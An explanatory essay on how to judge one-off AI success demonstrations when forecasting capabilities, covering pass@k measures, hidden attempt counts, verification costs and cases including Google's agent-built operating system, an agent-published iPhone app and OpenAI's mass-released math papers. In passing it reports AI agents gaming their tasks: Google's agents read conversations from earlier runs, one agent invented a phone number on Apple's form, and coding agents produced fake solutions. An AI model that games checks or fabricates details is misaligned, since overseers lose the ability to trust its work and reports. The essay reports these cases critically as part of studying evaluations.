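# How to weigh single-success demonstrations when forecasting AI capabilities

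## What a single success is, and the terms needed to judge it

A single-success demonstration is a published case in which an AI system did a task at least once, with no success rate measured over repeated attempts. Companies and researchers now publish such cases often. In a typical one from May, Google (2026) reported that a team of its AI agents had written a basic operating system that could run the video game Doom, for about $917 in model fees. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes actions on its own.

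A viewer might conclude that agents can write an operating system, that they usually succeed when asked to, or that companies everywhere will soon give them such projects. It is easy to move from one claim to the next without noticing that each needs different evidence. Google's team encouraged all three. They wrote "It worked" of the operating system, added that a photo editor, a messaging app and a collaboration platform had followed, all "with the same results", and judged that affordable agent teams were "not that far away".

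One genuine success is enough to show that something can happen, but it takes work to confirm that the success was genuine. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates the transcript of a run (the full record of what the agent wrote and did) from its outcome (the state of things at the end). A booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation is in the airline's database.

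Showing that an agent usually succeeds at a task requires a record of its failures as well as its successes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, treats one completed run as useful evidence that a task is feasible, but one that leaves open how often an agent would succeed. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, the agent beat the baseline method the testers supplied in only 1 of 15 full runs. A video of that run would have been accurate, but a viewer who assumed it was typical would have been badly wrong.

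A claim that an AI capability will soon be widespread is a forecast, so it needs evidence of how success rates change from one model to the next, what a run costs, and how long earlier first successes took to become routine. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that abilities which appear only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, so a one-off success gives firms and governments time to prepare. That is a good reason to take early successes seriously, but it does not establish when the abilities will become widespread. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

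### Existence proofs, best-of-many results and curated demos

An existence proof is a success that shows a system can do a task under some conditions, but not how often it would succeed. In an unusually well-documented example, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The team reported two dry runs, a cost of about $1,000 and five human interventions. They blamed four of the interventions on Apple's rules or a software crash, and one on the agent, which had lost track of its login details. They also released the logs, in which they had found that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's review form.

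Even with all of this on record, we can't infer a success rate from this one run. The same agent might get nine apps in ten through review, or one in five. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing, so approval doesn't settle the quality of the work either. The run does show that the task was within the agent's reach. A failed run would have been much weaker evidence that the task was out of reach, since agents also fail for incidental reasons, such as a website's check that visitors are human.

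A best-of-many result is the best score or output from several attempts. It leaves out the attempt count, which is the number of tries behind the success, including dry runs, discarded runs and unreported failures. It can also leave out how the winner was picked, which matters in practice. A programmer who has automatic tests for some code can let an agent try twenty times and keep the version that passes, so the best of twenty is a real, usable ability. Other tasks have no such check. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had agents handle refunds, bookings and insurance claims, and found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after making valid changes to the records. A manager would struggle to tell the good attempt from the others, and in a live system the bad ones would already have altered customers' accounts.

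In a curated demo, someone who usually has a stake in the result chooses what to show and narrates it. The demo can leave out the failures, the retries, the human help, the instructions and even the finished product. In a commentary on Google's operating system, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues objected that Google had not released the full prompt, the code or the logs. They still warned against dismissing single long runs as hype. Long tasks are expensive, so nobody will repeat them hundreds of times, and a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with automatic grading, cannot easily cover them. Anthropic, for example, spent about $20,000 having agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions.

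One publication can be all of these at once. A curated demo may show the best of many attempts, but it is still an existence proof if the success was genuine.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Researchers who repeat their runs use three measures. pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a company needs the agent to get the same request right every time.

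*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at rebooking a flight 70% of the time, so its pass@1 is 70%. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, which leaves a 97% chance of at least one success in three tries. The chance of three successes in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Both figures describe the same agent on the same task, so an advertiser could truthfully quote 97% and a worried customer could truthfully quote 34%.

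Real agents show the same spread. Li and colleagues ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 500 software repairs and calculated the measures for five attempts.

| Model and test | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks (Li and colleagues) | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
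| DeepSWE-preview, software repairs (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, software repairs (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The flight example concerns a single task, but a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, which changes what the average means. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software engineering work, measured a pass@1 of 43.5% for GPT-5.4. If the model had a 43.5% chance on every task, it would solve only about 8% of them three times out of three. It solved 29% that consistently, because it solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The pattern is even clearer for Claude Opus 5, which had a pass@1 of 66.5% on the business tasks of Li and colleagues and solved 47.5% of them on all 20 attempts.

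If someone picks one of a model's successful runs from that test at random, the chance that it comes from a task the model solved all 20 times is 71% for Claude Opus 5 (47.5 divided by 66.5) and 21% for Qwen3.8-27B. The two runs could look alike, but only a success from Claude Opus 5 would usually reflect a dependable ability.

All three measures describe a model as it stands. Developers can make a model's occasional successes more common by rewarding the runs that succeeded. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B in this way, its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, still far short of its pass@20 before the training. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k neither predicts a model's performance after training nor sets a limit on it. A high pass@k is some reason to expect that training will improve a model, but it doesn't show how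 large the improvement will be.

### Why the same model gives different results

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one at random, with more probable tokens picked more often, in a process called sampling. Engineers can turn off this randomness by setting a control called temperature to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

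A model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different answers from one model that was sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token scores highest.

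Small differences between runs hardly matter in a short answer, but they grow when an agent acts on what it has written. Bjarnason and colleagues followed two runs of one model, both at temperature zero, on the same repair to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The runs matched for 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Over whole benchmarks, the gap between the highest and lowest scores from ten runs with identical settings was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. One agent averaged 23.9% and reached 26.4% in its best run, so a developer who reported only that run would have gained 2.5 points from luck.

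The agent's environment varies too, as websites change and tools time out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that changing only the computing resources given to an agent could move its score on one coding benchmark by 6 percentage points.

### Terms for weighing a success

A scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around a model that let it act as an agent. A success is the result of the model and its scaffold together. Raghavendra and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 43.5% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 38.0% in a minimal one. The effect on token use can be far larger. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran the same models in three scaffolds and found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of forty. A forecaster who credits a success to the model alone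 may wrongly expect it to carry over to another setting.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may appear to work out an answer that it is actually recalling. Contamination can also affect demonstrations. Small operating systems are, as Google acknowledged, a common student exercise with plenty of public code, so a model could have learned much of the solution in training. One check is to compare the agent's work with known solutions. Raghavendra and colleagues did this for two of their three kinds of task and found no clear evidence of leaked answers.

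A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases, and it is the starting point for a forecast. A forecaster estimating whether the *ResearchGym* agent will beat the baseline on its next full run should start near 1 in 15 and adjust from there.

How far a forecast should move after a success depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If an agent succeeds either 70% or 10% of the time, and nobody knows which, a success on its only attempt is seven times as probable under the first hypothesis, so the ratio is 7 and the success is informative. If the developers kept trying until something worked, both kinds of agent would eventually produce a video of a success, and the ratio would fall towards 1, where the evidence carries no weight. This is a selection effect, the distortion that arises when successes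 are more likely to be shown than failures, as they usually are in videos that developers release.

When a new demonstration appears, a forecaster first defines the exact question, because a single success is enough to settle some questions. The forecaster then looks for the number of attempts and calculates how far to move from the base rate. Exam scores, contest results and time horizons (the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate) each need to be interpreted differently. The forecaster then estimates how long a first success takes to become routine, and checks the whole method against earlier predictions.

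## Deciding whether one success settles the question

Two people could answer "Can AI agents publish an iPhone app?" with 95% and 20% without disagreeing about AI, because they interpret the question differently. One might be asking whether an agent has ever done so, as happened when Apple approved the breathing-exercise app in the run by Kapoor and colleagues. The other might be deciding whether to cancel a contract with a software firm, and so be asking whether agents can do it reliably.

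To make the question usable, a forecaster specifies how often the agent must succeed, how much it may spend, how much help it may get from people, and who checks the result. The question also needs a deadline, unless it concerns something that may already have happened. Specifying these details turns the vague question into at least three precise ones.

| What the forecaster wants to know | Precise question |
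|---|---|
| Is it possible? | Has Apple approved at least one new app that an AI agent wrote and submitted, at any cost and with any amount of human help? |
| Is it dependable? | By the end of 2027, will Apple approve at least eight of ten apps that one agent writes from ideas chosen in advance, for under $200 each and with no human help? |
| Is the work good? | By the end of 2027, will paid testers find every advertised feature working in at least eight of ten such apps, on the same budget and again with no human help? |

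The run by Kapoor and colleagues settles only whether an agent can do the task at all. Writing the conditions down beforehand stops enthusiasts from later treating one approval as proof of dependability, and sceptics from adding new conditions once the agent has met the old ones.

### When one success is enough

Sometimes people want the result itself and don't care whether the agent could produce it again. One success is then enough if the result keeps its value once someone has found it and others can check it with little effort. Two cases from 2026 meet both conditions.

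The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put into its modern form in 1939, concerns polynomial maps. These take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, different inputs close to that point give different outputs, so the map is reversible nearby. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must be reversible as a whole.

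On July 19 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a map that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. It turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, no two inputs could share an output. But *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives three inputs that do. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, the last expression is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

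Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must be zero, but a polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that he woke the next morning to find the result already checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it independently with a different program. Mathematicians could therefore accept the result without trusting Anthropic or knowing how many attempts Fable had made, since a valid counterexample disproves the conjecture even if a thousand failed maps came before it.

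Mathematicians learned from the counterexample within days. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026), which extends the construction to every dimension above two, reports that another mathematician had an infinite family of counterexamples a day after the announcement, and that a geometric explanation followed three days after that. These results bear on an objection from Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. He argues that one counterexample matters far less than a proof of the conjecture would have, because mathematicians want to learn something from an answer.

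Tao's version of the explanation needs little more than school algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. The factors can still be told apart after a small change to the cubic, so the multiplication is reversible nearby. The counterexample is a three-dimensional slice of this multiplication. People worked out this explanation after the model had produced the counterexample.

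Elliptic-curve cryptography is a common way to sign websites and software so that others can verify them. In 2000 NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of curves for it. Each curve was generated from a seed, an arbitrary 20-byte number. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected a back door. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateur investigators looked into it, and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty.

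*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that had been started with the time on the computer's clock.

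In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes how he checked this by reimplementing the procedure. If the generator starts at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd 20-byte candidate it produces is the published seed of P-256, one of the standard curves. Luck can't explain the match, because trying 10,000 candidates for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years would cover fewer than a trillion of the roughly 10⁴⁸ possible seeds.

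The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half. This doesn't cast doubt on where the seeds came from, and it would have given the NSA little freedom to plant a back door. Valsorda estimates that if the NSA could choose the starting time, it would have had about a billion seeds to pick from (30 bits of freedom). The best-known proposal for planting a weakness relied on 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many seeds.

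### What a verified success costs

Cheap checking makes a low success rate affordable. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average, and someone has to pay for each attempt and check it. If failures do no harm and every attempt has the same chance:

cost per verified success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking) / success rate

Suppose an agent succeeds on 1% of its attempts, and each attempt costs $20. If a program can check each answer for $1, a verified success costs $21 / 0.01, or $2,100, on average. If an expert has to spend half a day checking each answer, at $500 per answer, a verified success costs $520 / 0.01, or $52,000, on average, even though the agent is equally capable.

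By the same formula, checking makes up 96% of the total cost when the expert charges $500, so halving the price of the model saves only about 2%. Raising the success rate to 10% cuts the total to $5,200. A forecaster who expects an ability to spread because models are getting cheaper should therefore first find out what checking costs.

The assumption that failures do no harm doesn't hold for work on customer accounts. Suppose an agent handles refunds at 50 cents an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, and each mistake costs the company $200 in lost money and staff time. The average attempt then costs $20.50 (50 cents plus a tenth of $200), and each success costs about $22.78. Without the damage, each success would cost about 56 cents. A correct refund also has no value for the next customer. Checking is hard too, because failed attempts often look like successful ones, as Li and colleagues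 found. A video of one perfect refund is therefore almost worthless to such a company.

The success rate that matters depends on the task. An autopilot's value depends almost entirely on eliminating the last fraction of a per cent of failures. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, though higher is better, provided someone can pay for the failures and recognise the success. At one success in a million attempts, with the same $20 attempts and $1 checks, a breakthrough would cost $21 million. That would be a low price for a cure for a major cancer, but checking each candidate cure would cost far more than $1.

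### When the checker makes mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumes that checks catch every wrong answer, but real checks miss some. Automatic tests miss bugs, and Apple's reviewers missed the dead sound switch in the breathing-exercise app.

Suppose an agent is right 1% of the time, and a checker passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The checker passes the 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, about 17%, are right. A developer who published the first answer to pass would be publishing a mistake about five times out of six.

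The same checker works well with a better agent. If the agent is right half the time, about 95% of the accepted answers are right. A 5% error rate does little harm when most answers are right, but it makes accepted answers unreliable when very few are, which is when people make many attempts and keep the one that passes.

A poor checker also makes an agent look cheaper than it is. At $21 for each attempt and check, the 595 accepted answers cost about $353 each, but the 100 right ones cost $2,100 each. Adding a second checker with the same error rate would raise the share of accepted answers that are right to about 80% if the two checkers made mistakes independently. They may not, since a plausible wrong answer can get past both. To reach 90%, a single checker could pass no more than about one wrong answer in 900.

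The Jacobian counterexample is very unlikely to have been accepted by mistake, because a wrong map has almost no chance of passing both an exact calculation and two separate proof checkers. Essays, business plans and medical diagnoses have no such check, so when a success of that kind is published, a forecaster should ask how often its reviewers would have passed a bad one.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

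The claim that a model cannot do a task covers every prompt, tool and budget that someone might try, so one genuine success refutes it. A failure rules out much less, because the tester may have written a poor prompt, left out a tool or stopped too early. The writer Gwern Branwen made this point in 2020 about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, arguing that sampling a model's answers can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't.

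Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. An agent with a 3% success rate will fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 100 straight failures don't rule out a 3% rate, which would be very useful for work that is easy to check. The failures are also weak evidence about how the agent would perform with a better scaffold. They are stronger evidence when the testers badly wanted the agent to succeed, had plenty of money, and tried many different approaches.

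Even then, these results are evidence about what AI can do now. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points to a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do. The table left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, the abilities that mattered most by 2025. Erdil argues that extrapolating from past progress often works for tasks that AI already does with minimal competence, but works badly for tasks that it can't do yet. If that is right, a first success is also useful to forecasters because it may mark the start of a measurable trend.

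A success refutes only the claim that matches its conditions, and human help is the most common complication. Anthropic reported two attacks on cryptographic algorithms by its model Claude Mythos Preview and described the work as mostly autonomous. For the attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, a researcher worked alongside the model over the course of a week. For the attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, another researcher built a scaffold, and the model then found the attack on its own. The HAWK result shows that the model can contribute to such an attack, but only the AES result shows that it can find one by itself once it has the right scaffold. In the Jacobian conjecture case, one mathematician suggested the problem and another gave it to Fable, so the success is poor evidence of what Fable would do for someone with no mathematical training.

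A copied solution is a more serious problem. If an agent reproduces code from its training data, that disproves the claim that it can't produce the program, but gives little evidence that it could write a program nobody has written before. This objection doesn't apply to the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because there was no known solution to copy.

A task may also turn out to be easier than it looked. The curve seeds had puzzled people for over 25 years, but the people searching had a false lead. Claude deserves credit for the idea they had missed, which was to try an ordinary generator with clock times from the late 1990s. That left few enough possibilities for a computer to search. The age of a puzzle partly reflects how many people worked on it and where they looked, so a forecaster shouldn't treat "unsolved for 25 years" as a measure of difficulty.

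### Benchmarks as evidence of what AI cannot do

For years, developers used low benchmark scores to argue that their models couldn't do dangerous things, even though a better prompt might have raised the scores. The bigger problem now is that the scores are no longer low. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model had reached the top of the tests that the company had used to rule out certain advanced abilities in earlier models. To decide whether it could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff, who said it couldn't. Outsiders have reason to be wary of a developer's survey of its own employees.

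Testers can write harder benchmarks, but at great expense. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models might master the tasks before the benchmark was finished.

Unsolved problems are one alternative to benchmarks, since no answer exists for a model to have memorised. But after someone publishes a solution, later models may have seen it in training, so testers can't fairly reuse the problem on them. As benchmarks run out, more of the evidence about the best models will come from single successes on problems like these. Forecasters will be able to estimate a success rate only if developers also report the problems their models failed to solve.

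## Finding out how many attempts lie behind a demonstration

Developers who publish a success often leave out the number of attempts, so a forecaster has to infer it from what they did disclose. A developer might run an agent twenty times on one project and film the only run that worked, in which case the agent is unreliable at that project. Another might give an agent twenty different projects, once each, and film the only one it finished. That agent may be reliable at the filmed project and useless at the others. The two videos could look the same, so a forecaster needs to know the number of tasks as well as the number of runs.

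### Seven questions to ask

1. How many times did agents run on this task? Dry runs, abandoned runs and runs with other models all count. If the developers give no number, assume several, because first runs usually expose faults in the setup. Try the forecast with a low guess and a high one, such as 3 and 30, and see whether the conclusion changes.
2. How many other tasks did the developers try? If they don't tell, assume that they showed one of their best results.
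3. How many prompts and scaffolds did they go through? Every rewrite after a failure gives the agent another chance. If the history is missing, assume that the developers tuned the setup to this task, and expect worse results on a new one.
4. What did people do, before the run as well as during it? If the answer is vague, assume that someone helped where agents usually get stuck, such as at logins and after software crashes.
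5. What could the agent have copied? It might have used the internet, files from earlier runs or its training data. Where public solutions exist and nobody has compared them with the agent's work, assume that it drew on them.
6. Who checked the result, and how? If only the developers did, believe the features they showed working and assume nothing about the rest.
7. What did the developers release? If they released no code, prompts or logs, the other six answers rest on their word.

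These assumptions describe an ordinary project, not a dishonest one. Engineers do dry runs, fix what breaks and show what works.

Some of the large numbers in these announcements are counts of agents or working sessions, not attempts. Google's operating system took 93 subagents (agents that another agent starts and directs), and Anthropic's compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions. In both cases the agents were adding to one shared project, so each project counts as a single attempt.

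### Google's operating system

Google didn't say how many attempts lay behind the operating system it showed in May, but its account implies at least four runs. The first run to produce a complete system finished suspiciously fast. The team found that the agents had been reading conversations left over from "past runs", so there had been at least two earlier runs. The team added measures against cheating and started over, and that run produced the published system. An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also failed at the task, though Google doesn't say how many times it tried. The price of $916.92 covers only the successful run. Four runs of that size would have cost about $3,700, which is still very little for an operating system.

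Google named four other projects and reported success on all of them. Besides the three apps, the agents had reproduced a small version of AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games. A company launching a product has little reason to list its failures, and Google listed none, so we can't estimate the agents' success rate from these reports.

The claim that the system came from a "single prompt" is harder to judge. Rabanser and colleagues call it misleading, because Google admits further down that the prompt was "many thousands of lines" long. But Google's sentence is ambiguous, because it appears in a description of how the team set up its agents, with one to divide up the work and others to write code, review it, attack it and look for cheating. The request for an operating system may have been short, and the thousands of lines may have been standing instructions for the agents.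 Google published neither. Either way, people wrote a lot of text before the run began, and nobody outside Google knows how many drafts they wrote.

Rabanser and colleagues also ask whether Google had tuned its scaffold for building operating systems. The other projects are some evidence that it hadn't. Outsiders can test this, because Google made the same agent team available to subscribers on a $200-a-month plan.

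Google wrote that the final run had no guidance or corrections from a human. The scaffold automatically shut down and restarted agents that got stuck. The critics complain that Google never defined human intervention, so a reader can't tell whether anyone approved a step or restarted the run by hand. People certainly helped between runs, since the team noticed the cheating and stopped it.

One agent acted as an auditor and looked for faked work, such as code that printed the answer a test expected. This audit wouldn't necessarily catch code that the model remembered from a student project. Rabanser and colleagues point out that Google reported no comparison with public operating systems or search of the logs for copying.

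The team could play Doom on the resulting system. Google admitted that the code fell short of what veteran developers would write and that the system couldn't do floating-point arithmetic (calculations with decimals) or isolate programs from one another for safety. Google released a short video, the cost and the token count. Its critics credit it for disclosing the cost, which many similar reports leave out.

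Despite these objections, Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the run adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods, with little or no human help, without getting stuck. One reader replied beneath their commentary that this doesn't follow, because Google hadn't released enough information to show whether the agents got stuck. That is a fair point about this run alone, but the conclusion depends on much less than Google's own claims do. Even if the team made ten attempts with a carefully tuned scaffold, and the model remembered much of the code, a run of 15,314 model calls still ended in a working system. The conclusion would fail only if Google were wrong about the absence of human help. Anthropic's compiler, which outsiders could inspect, also supports the conclusion.

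### The compiler, the browser and the iPhone app

Anthropic's compiler does better on the seven questions. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it over two weeks in early 2026. He had given the same task to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any big real-world project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. This record of weaker results on a fixed task is more useful to a forecaster than the final success alone, because it shows how quickly the ability grew.

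Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. When the agents kept breaking old features while adding new ones, he built stricter automatic checks. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux, he changed the setup so that GCC, an established compiler, handled most of the files and each agent could look for different bugs in the rest. The agents wrote the compiler, but an expert watched for problems and redesigned their tests, so a firm without such an expert should expect worse results.

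The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up a solution, but they could have remembered one, since the code of several good compilers is public. Carlini listed the compiler's shortcomings himself. On ordinary PC processors, it needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux, and its output runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. He also released the code, so other people could look for more shortcomings. The programmer Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed it and was generally impressed. But according to Kapoor and colleagues, some users complained that it couldn't compile "hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, without extra setup.

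Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had a similar reception in January. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced a web browser that agents had built in a week without human intervention. He wrote that it "kind of works", and the post got more than 6 million views. The browser had over a million lines of code and could display simple websites, but users complained that its welcome page froze. According to Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's engineers "ended up" with a scaffold in which some agents planned, others did the work, and a judge decided after each cycle whether the project was finished. The wording suggests that they had tried other arrangements first. The judge was also an AI agent, so people still needed to try the browser to check that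 it worked.

Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about the compiler and the browser because neither developer had made clear what the project was measuring. Both projects were very impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for days on a well-defined task, but much less impressive as software that someone might want to use.

The iPhone app has the clearest attempt count of the four. Kapoor and colleagues did two dry runs, but neither submitted anything to Apple, so the agent won approval on its only submission. The agent lost the login details and invented a phone number, but only the first error needed human help. The team also spent about eight hours preparing the computer and accounts. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run gives no evidence of how the agent would have handled a rejection, and dealing with rejections might take up most of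 a less fortunate developer's time.

### Why run a test only once

Kapoor and colleagues defend tests like this one as early warnings. Such a warning requires evidence of what an agent can do with plenty of money and with people removing incidental obstacles. A hundred runs of the app test would cost $100,000 and produce an average that the warning doesn't need.

The team's result shows why Apple might not want to wait for a success rate. Writing and submitting the app cost only about $25. Nearly all the rest of the $1,000 went on having the agent check whether Apple had replied, at first every five minutes. A spammer could prepare the accounts once and then submit thousands of apps. Even if Apple rejected nine out of ten, each approved app would cost only about $250. The team told Apple about the test four weeks before publishing it.

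They also concede that nobody can repeat such a test exactly, because websites and rules change. Luck may matter more than the difference between two models, so one run of each can't show which is better. They add that the record of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full, and that judging the result may take an expert. An agent with internet access may also succeed only because someone has posted a solution, and more solutions appear online all the time.

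Human help can also make it hard to tell what the agent contributed. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and others asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own and produced fake solutions, but one succeeded when a person guided it. Anyone who read only about the guided round would have badly overestimated what the agents could do alone.

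### What a known attempt count adds

In August OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. That figure remains hearsay, but it shows how little the ten solutions revealed on their own, since they were compatible with success rates of both 2% and 100%.

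In a much larger release on October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried.

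On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it had released the day before. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. Three withdrawals would have been alarming among ten papers, but they are less than half a per cent of 722. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. More errors could still emerge, since mathematicians had only just begun reviewing the papers when the three were withdrawn, and Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of the results came with complete proofs in Lean.

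The number of attempts also gives a better idea of the cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. That average leaves out the failures. OpenAI made nearly 11 attempts per result and about 17 per full solution. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000 and each full solution roughly $1,700 to $17,000. These are low prices for solutions to open problems, but much higher than the average for successes suggests.

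The count leaves some questions open. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, but this describes only the successes. If OpenAI tried the unsolved problems more than once, the success rate per attempt was below 9%. The best-known result, on where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, came from outside the standard procedure and probably took far more computing, so the 9% isn't a guide to results of that kind. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

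A success rate also depends on which problems the developers chose, as an earlier project shows. A public website lists hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a Google system on 700 problems that the site had marked as open. The test produced 13 useful answers. Five appeared to be new solutions, and the other eight were to problems that already had solutions in the literature. Experts graded 200 of the system's proposed answers and found 137 wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a trivial or misread version of the question. If a company had published only the five new solutions, its report would have been true but would have left out more than 99% of the problems it had tried.

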